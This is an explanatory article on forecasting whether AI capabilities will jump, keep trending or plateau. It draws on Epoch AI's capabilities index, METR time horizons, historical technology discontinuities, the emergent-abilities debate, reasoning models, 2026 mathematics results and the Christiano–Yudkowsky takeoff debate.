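# How likely is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and how likely is a plateau?

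## What do forecasters mean by a jump, a plateau and a continued trend?

Most recent progress in artificial intelligence has come from large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train on very large amounts of text and code. The best of these models write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks on a computer. Forecasters usually spread their probability over three outcomes: a jump well above the recent trend, a continuation of that trend, or a plateau, in which capabilities level off. Before estimating how likely each outcome is, they need a way to measure capabilities over several years and a rule for deciding which measurements count as a jump or a plateau.

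AI capabilities are usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks. In its data, OpenAI's GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in March 2023, which left almost no room to measure further improvement. GPT-4o, a successor from May 2024, scored zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so that benchmark cannot distinguish it from weaker models. Much of the debate about the pace of AI relies on two measures that avoid these limits.

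### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one scale. If researchers have run models A and B on an easy test, and models B and C on a hard one, they can use B's results to place all three on the same scale, even though A and C have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a statistical model similar to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

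Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and a together from the scores alone, without using systems' release dates or the amount of computing power that went into them. Any steady rise in the ECI over time therefore comes from the scores, not from an assumption about dates.

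Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

An overall index also hides how much a model's abilities vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A jump in one field could move the overall index only slightly.

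### The time horizon

The other measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR collects software tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, and either times people on them or estimates how long they would need. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Success falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

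Horizons are measured in human working time, not the time the AI spends. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. As the researcher Ajeya Cotra explained in forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, this means METR's curve predicts that the model solves about half of the programming tasks that take around five hours for an expert without prior knowledge of the project. It should solve a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

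The time horizon estimate is imprecise for strong models. The data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give the 289-minute estimate an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, or roughly 2 to 20 hours. A new model could have twice the horizon of the last one without METR being able to show it.

There is also a dispute over how well the measure reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the benchmark trend would overstate the pace of practical gains as well as their level. A constant overstatement would matter little here because it would not change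 the trend's slope.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Both measures use a logarithmic scale. An increase in the time horizon from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same amount of progress as an increase from 5 to 10 hours. In the ECI, the logarithm applies to the odds of success, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On a given benchmark, a fixed gain in capability always multiplies those odds by the same factor.

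A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, a rise from 10% to 20% by 2.25, and a rise from 10% to 12% by only 1.23. Measured in odds, then, the rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as the one from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists failing to appreciate this as one reason his forecasts were too low.

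When benchmark scores are plotted as percentages, steady progress looks slow near the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the more abrupt the middle looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems, slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles, slope 0.21). A model needs about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At a steady 15.5 points a year, that climb takes more than two years on WeirdML and ten months on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the effect to test design, because a test with questions of roughly equal difficulty is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive to differences between the rest.

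FrontierMath scores have followed this pattern. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) scored 1%, OpenAI's o3 (ECI 144) 10% and GPT-5 (ECI 150) 25%. The score rose by 9 percentage points over the first 14 points of ECI and by 15 over the next 6. The relationship is only approximate, since GPT-5 mini also has an ECI of 144 but scored 20%.

The hardest tier of FrontierMath is a more dramatic example. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88% on a revised version of the tier. Despite this apparent jump, the two models are only about 12 ECI points apart, which is less than a year of ordinary progress.

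### Definitions that data can settle

A *continued trend* means that new record-setting models score about as high as the trend in earlier records would predict. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they were released, from September 2024 to June 2026, with a 90% prediction interval. For mid-November 2026, the predicted score is 168, and the interval is about 164 to 174.

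A *capability jump* is a gain in general ability far larger, over a short time, than that line predicts. An *acceleration* is a lasting rise in the slope of the line. A *plateau* is a lasting fall in the slope to well below its previous value, so one disappointing release does not make a plateau. "Far", "lasting" and "well below" have no natural thresholds, and a forecaster who wants a checkable question has to choose numbers in advance. An invented example with a starting trend of 14 points a year shows why jumps and accelerations get mixed up:

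| Outcome | ECI at the start | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued trend, 14 points a year | 168 | 182 | 196 |
| Jump of 14 points, then the old rate | 182 | 196 | 210 |
| Acceleration to 28 points a year | 168 | 196 | 224 |
| Plateau at 3 points a year | 168 | 171 | 174 |

After one year, the jump and the acceleration have produced the same score, so telling them apart requires scores from during the year or after it. A slowdown could show up fairly quickly. If the next record-holder after Claude Fable 5 (162.5 in June 2026) had beaten it only slightly in late September, the new score would already have been below Epoch AI's interval. It would take much longer to establish that the slowdown was lasting.

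Real data can contain a jump and an acceleration together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, including one straight line, two separate lines, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted later models. The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures.

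They also had to account for the frequency of releases, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying rate has not changed. They removed this effect by filling in daily values between releases, and their broad conclusions still held.

### Measuring a jump in years

ECI points mean little to most people, so it helps to convert a jump into time:

size of jump in years = (model's score − trend value at its release) / points gained per year before the jump

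According to figures on Planned Obsolescence, the top score was 154 in early 2026 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 169.5 in early 2027. A model that scored 185 then would be a one-year jump, because it would be 15.5 points above the trend, at a level expected in early 2028. The same method works for time horizons if one counts doublings. If horizons double every six months, a model with four times the expected horizon is two doublings, or one year, ahead.

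The size of a jump, measured in months of progress, depends on which trend's rate is used. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models started in September 2024, about 4.7 points above its line for older models. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the older models' rate of 6 points a year, but only about four months at the later rate of 14 points a year.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, had a record ECI of 174. That is 6 points above the trend value of 168, or about five months of progress at a rate of 14 points a year. This figure is rough because Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two calculations, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. The score of 174 is also at the edge of the prediction interval, and Bogaart and colleagues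 call it "just one data point".

### Laboratory, public and economy

Jumps in a laboratory's capabilities, in what the public sees and in economic effects can come at different times, and any of them can happen without the others. OpenAI's o3 shows the gap between laboratory and public. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best FrontierMath score rose from about 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced the model in December 2024. The version released to the public in April 2025 scored 10% in Epoch AI's data. The test conditions differed, so the model itself may not account for the whole gap. Still, someone who dated the jump by the announcement would have recorded a different event from someone who dated it by the release.

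Steady progress can also look like a jump to outsiders if a company keeps improving its models but releases nothing for a year. METR has plotted Anthropic's models with unreleased ones included, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways, once with public models only. dprkay, who is pseudonymous, leans towards a substantial jump with Mythos, a new Anthropic model family, followed by a moderate acceleration. This is one reader's interpretation, and METR could share almost none of the relevant data.

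Economic effects lag further behind. Todd found in October 2026 that mathematics scores and AI companies' revenue had far exceeded most forecasts, while large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions may explain some of this 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, which would leave most of the gap unexplained.

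### Fast takeoff without a break

"Takeoff" is the older word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A fast takeoff would happen before people could respond, and could leave a single project far ahead of everyone else.

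In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead expected somewhat weaker systems to change the world substantially before any transformative one arrived. He called this a slow takeoff, and his test for it was that world output would complete a doubling within four years before it first completed a doubling within one year. An economy that doubles in four years would still be growing several times faster than the world economy does now.

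"Fast" describes how long it takes to get from one level of capability to another, while a discontinuity is a break from the earlier path. If the ECI rose by 15 points in one year, 30 in the next and 60 in the year after, progress would be extremely rapid, but each release could still follow smoothly from the one before it. A forecaster who kept updating the curve might never see a break, while one who kept using the first year's rate would be 60 points too low after three years, which is four years of progress at that rate. People who agree that AI could become very powerful very quickly may therefore still disagree about whether there will be a jump.

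### Distributions, medians and tails

Forecasters usually give a probability distribution rather than a single number. The distribution shows how likely they think each range of results is, and they think the result is as likely to fall above the median as below it. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 had a median of $110 billion, a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. This means a one-in-five chance of revenue below $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of revenue above $300 billion. The distribution is skewed upwards, with the 80th percentile $190 billion above the median and the 20th percentile $50 billion below it.

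The median also differs from the mode, the most likely result. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median.

The tails are the far ends of the distribution, where large jumps and hard plateaus usually sit. A forecaster can have a median that is on trend and still see a real chance of something drastic. Cotra's median for the ECI at the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly on trend. In the same set of forecasts, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be close to fully automated by then, and a 5% chance of an AI that outperforms the leading human expert in every field.

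However, reading tail probabilities off a trend chart is risky. Epoch AI's 90% interval leaves 5% above and 5% below, assuming the straight-line trend continues. A forecaster who doubts that assumption has to put more probability outside the interval.

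## Have technologies, and AI itself, jumped or stalled before?

To estimate how likely the AI trend is to break, forecasters can start with how often trends in other technologies have broken. They can then raise or lower this base rate using evidence about AI. The main source on jumps is a study by AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group. For plateaus, forecasters mostly have individual cases.

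### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and book production. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for historical data on quantities that each change should have affected.

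They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as one can do with the ECI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that rises from 600 to 800 units in five years. At the earlier trend of 2 units a year, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear break from a well-established trend, which ruled out points far above a noisy or sparse one.

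They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and came from ten events, since one event can break several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including these five:

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
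| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Fastest ocean liners | About four times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives up to about twice as powerful as TNT, by weight | About 4,500 times as powerful |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 14 hours to carry a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 24 minutes |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Worked up to about 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

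Several of these jumps came from a steady trend that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first non-stop flight then added sixteen years of gains in speed to the transatlantic record at once. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors came instead from recent discoveries in basic physics.

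Jumps were also more common in quantities that were not a technology's main purpose. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. Nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but they did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

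### From the count to a probability

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Each trend averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI produced ten record-setting models a year, a 1.4% chance for each would give about a 13% chance of at least one such jump a year. The historical yearly rate is much lower because many of the older trends went decades or centuries between records, so neither figure transfers directly to AI.

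The study's size threshold is also too large to apply to current AI. A hundred years of progress at the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year would be 1,400 points, whereas forecasters today debate jumps of one or two years. The study included two AI trends: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and error rates in image recognition around AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012. Neither contained a ten-year jump, but Grace mentions that the best chess program in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' rules exclude that case, but a four-year lead in general ability would be a very large jump today.

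How many jumps a researcher counts also depends on the curve they expected. The SS Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the growth of British warships better.

### Technologies that levelled off

Two of the ten large jumps were immediately followed by long plateaus. Egyptian builders went from the Pyramid of Djoser to a pyramid 146.5 metres tall in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the Great Eastern. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years, so there was little reason to build another.

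Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster because more speed wasn't worth the cost. The jet airliners of the late 1950s cruised at 550 to 600 miles an hour, and today's airliners are no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Airlines and manufacturers instead cut costs and improved safety and range.

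Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, ran into a physical limit. The speed of Intel's desktop chips rose more than a hundredfold, from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors had also needed less voltage, which kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant. When the voltage stopped falling, faster chips overheated. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip, and total computing power kept growing. A forecast of a plateau would therefore have been right about clock speed but wrong about computing power. Forecasts of an AI plateau have the same ambiguity, because one training method can stop producing gains while another takes over.

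AI has had two "winters", periods in which funding and confidence collapsed. The first came in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on toy problems failed when the number of possibilities grew. The British government then withdrew support from most AI research, and the US defence research agency also made cuts. The second winter began in the late 1980s, after companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. These were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

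AI has had two winters in the seventy years since the field's founding workshop in 1956, which would imply roughly a 3% chance per year that a new one begins. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events, and it counts funding collapses, which may be more or less common than plateaus in capability. The chess ratings in the AI Impacts study kept rising smoothly through the second winter. In the late 1980s, as expert systems were failing, researchers also developed much of the neural-network training behind today's models.

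### Do skills appear suddenly as models grow?

Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that language models gain some skills abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and larger versions scored far better.

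Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was responsible for the apparent jumps. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays low and then climbs sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise in its arithmetic scores largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

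Later work has supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word. On some tests, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit, so scoring rules do not explain every case. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task and found that scores then began to rise at a lower level of general ability. They used this to predict when larger models would acquire the skill, in some cases from models trained with a quarter as much computation.

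Most of these cases therefore look like a steady rise that crosses a threshold, and each concerns a particular task. The threshold can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong line may be useless, so an employer may care about the same all-or-nothing score that makes progress look abrupt. But the debate does not support inferring a jump in general ability from a sudden rise on one test.

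### Reasoning models, a new training method

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is better evidence of a real jump, because it came from a change in method. Earlier language models learned mainly by predicting text. For o1, previewed in September 2024, OpenAI added a long stage of reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce chains of steps that lead to good answers. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer.

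OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying exam for strong school students, while o1 solved an average of 74%. Both models came out in the same year, so anyone who followed only OpenAI's releases saw a sudden jump.

The rise was more gradual during training. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy improved smoothly with more computation for reinforcement learning, and also with more time for the model to work on each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar result in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where an experimental model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. The method also had forerunners. By 2022, researchers had shown that models did better on word problems when prompted to write out their steps. Reinforcement learning gave companies a new way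 to improve models, and they could make the early gains within months because they had spent so little on it before.

The gains were also uneven across fields. OpenAI's own human raters preferred o1's preview version to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for personal writing. On the ECI, the jump was worth only the four to nine months of progress mentioned earlier. The faster trend that followed, which Epoch AI's curve fits show, added more than the jump within a year. Grace also found that jumps and changes in the growth rate tended to come together in older technologies.

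### Mathematics in 2026

AI improved more abruptly in mathematics in 2026 than it has in any other field. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% in September.

Part of the rise from 38% to 88% may have come from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of those 19 problems had marked right answers wrong. A perfect model would then have scored only 62% on the old version, and the first two scores would need to be scaled up:

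| Model | Reported score | Score if every flawed problem was unwinnable | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 21% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 88% | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 98% | 49 |

On that assumption, each new record multiplied the odds by between four and seven, with no obvious break at Fable 5. The true correction is probably smaller, which would make the step at Fable 5 somewhat larger. The last figure is also imprecise, because a score of 98% on about forty problems means missing only one.

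Benchmark problems have known answers, but in May 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open questions too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists the early cases. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in algebra, found with Claude Fable 5. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

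djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a whole year was four. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* offers an older base rate: notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, about 0.35 of 100 problems should fall in six months. The observed number is some 90 times higher. The two lists differ in how their compilers chose the problems, but no plausible difference would explain a factor of that size.

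### A jump in ability, or a threshold?

The number of solutions jumped, but the ability behind them may have grown more steadily. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and got results on 372, with full solutions to about 6% of the problems posed. On 4,000 problems, a model that solves 0.1% produces four solutions, and one that solves 6% produces 240. A moderate gain in ability can therefore produce many more solutions once the easiest open problems come within reach.

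Controlled tests are consistent with this. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Scores rose gradually on First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven problems out of ten in June 2026. In October, First Proof (2026) reported nine out of ten for the best system and seven for GPT-6 Astra used directly, each two more than in the previous batch. Each batch has only ten problems, and the problems change each time, so a moderate jump might not show up in these figures.

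Heavier spending on computation also contributed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models write). By suddenly spending more, a developer can get a sudden result from a model whose ability has hardly changed. But heavier spending does not explain the October release, where Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result.

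The hardest results are more difficult to explain as problems that lay just past a threshold. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them before Anthropic's Claude raised the figure to more than 66% in August 2026. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie in the outer parts of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis on 20 November. There were intermediate steps, but the whole sequence took about three months.

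The advance spread quickly within mathematics. In early August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on Erdős problems. OpenAI's October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% of its results were single counterexamples, which could be lucky finds.

Outside mathematics, the change was smaller. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was 4 ECI points stronger in mathematics than overall. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gusev and Bernal Neira did find a similarly sudden change in neighbouring fields. They gave groups of agents a topic in optimisation or physical science, but no scientific ideas, and within weeks had more research notes and draft papers than they could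 review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some of the work came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for almost two months, and they conclude that models could do such research before anyone noticed. If so, the change seemed sudden partly because people tried the models late. On this evidence, mathematical results jumped in 2026, while general ability probably rose fast but much more smoothly.

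### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the relevance of the past

Christiano, who in 2018 predicted a slow takeoff, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, have argued for years, most famously in late 2021, about whether past trends can help predict a jump in AI. Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Companies have strong reasons to find and sell the slightly worse version, so they use up the easy improvements as they go. On this view, jumps should occur mostly in quantities that few people are trying to improve.

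AI Impacts' results fit this reasonably well. Product features had far more jumps than other quantities, and the three measures of overall value had none. But there were only three such measures, and they are hard to reconstruct, so the researchers could have missed jumps.

Yudkowsky doubts that smooth economic trends are the right comparison. He argues that the step from apes to humans shows that general intelligence can have a critical threshold, even without AI that improves itself. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans built cities and went to the Moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage that describes the idea as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". On this view, the weaker versions that Christiano expects might exist but be worth very little, so investors and forecasters would see no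 gradual build-up. Yudkowsky also objects that it is much harder to predict which curve will stay smooth, and what a given point on it will mean in practice, than to find a smooth curve afterwards.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology, so a modest change in the direction of selection could bring large gains that earlier selection had missed. AI companies constantly measure and pursue useful general ability. His argument seems the stronger one for abilities that companies already train for and sell. It is weaker for an ability whose value nobody recognises until it is nearly complete, or for a new training method, since reinforcement learning for reasoning offered large gains in 2024 that companies had mostly not yet pursued.

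Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction they disagreed on. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. As djbinder recalls, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard in the middle of 2025. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, this at least doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, because he thought it at least twice as likely. That is a modest shift, and it bears only indirectly on jumps, since Christiano could have been right that progress is smooth but wrong about its speed.

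AI's mathematical results in 2026 partly support both views. As Christiano expected, lesser results came first, beginning with Olympiad medals, then Erdős problems, then partial results on the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only six months after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which left very little time to act on the warning.

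## Is AI progress speeding up, holding steady or about to flatten?

Mathematics moved faster than most fields in 2026, so it is a poor guide to the pace of general ability. To estimate that pace, forecasters fit curves to the ECI and to METR's time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth appears as a straight line, lasting acceleration as a steepening curve, and an approaching limit as a flattening curve. At the end of 2025, analysts could still fit all three shapes to the time-horizon data. Extending them by about a year gives forecasts that differ by a factor of six.

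### Eight curves on four measures

The broadest test for a speed-up is Epoch AI's analysis of April 2026. The analysts used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML. They fitted eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
- two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
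- a line with a break, if the data favour one
- five curves that steepen over time: a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

The analysts judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the following six months of releases, so a curve that fit noise in the earlier data would score poorly.

The two independent lines fit best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several of the steepening curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concludes that the data are not enough to determine a growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that the acceleration happened once, around late 2024, and is over, while an exponential or a hyperbola would mean that it is continuing.

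A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be due to the test's restrictions. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could miss a modest change in the trend.

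The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Because they overlap, they provide weaker evidence than three independent measures would, and progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the analysis could compare steady progress with acceleration but could not detect an approaching plateau, although the broken line could have picked up a slowdown.

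### How long a doubling takes

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jump.

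In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit as it stood in October. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays the new doubling time from the news site The Information.

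| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 only | 185 days |
| | 2025 to August | 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's fit in Metavert, October 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 days |
| METR's update in Faisal, November 2026 | Recent leading models | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

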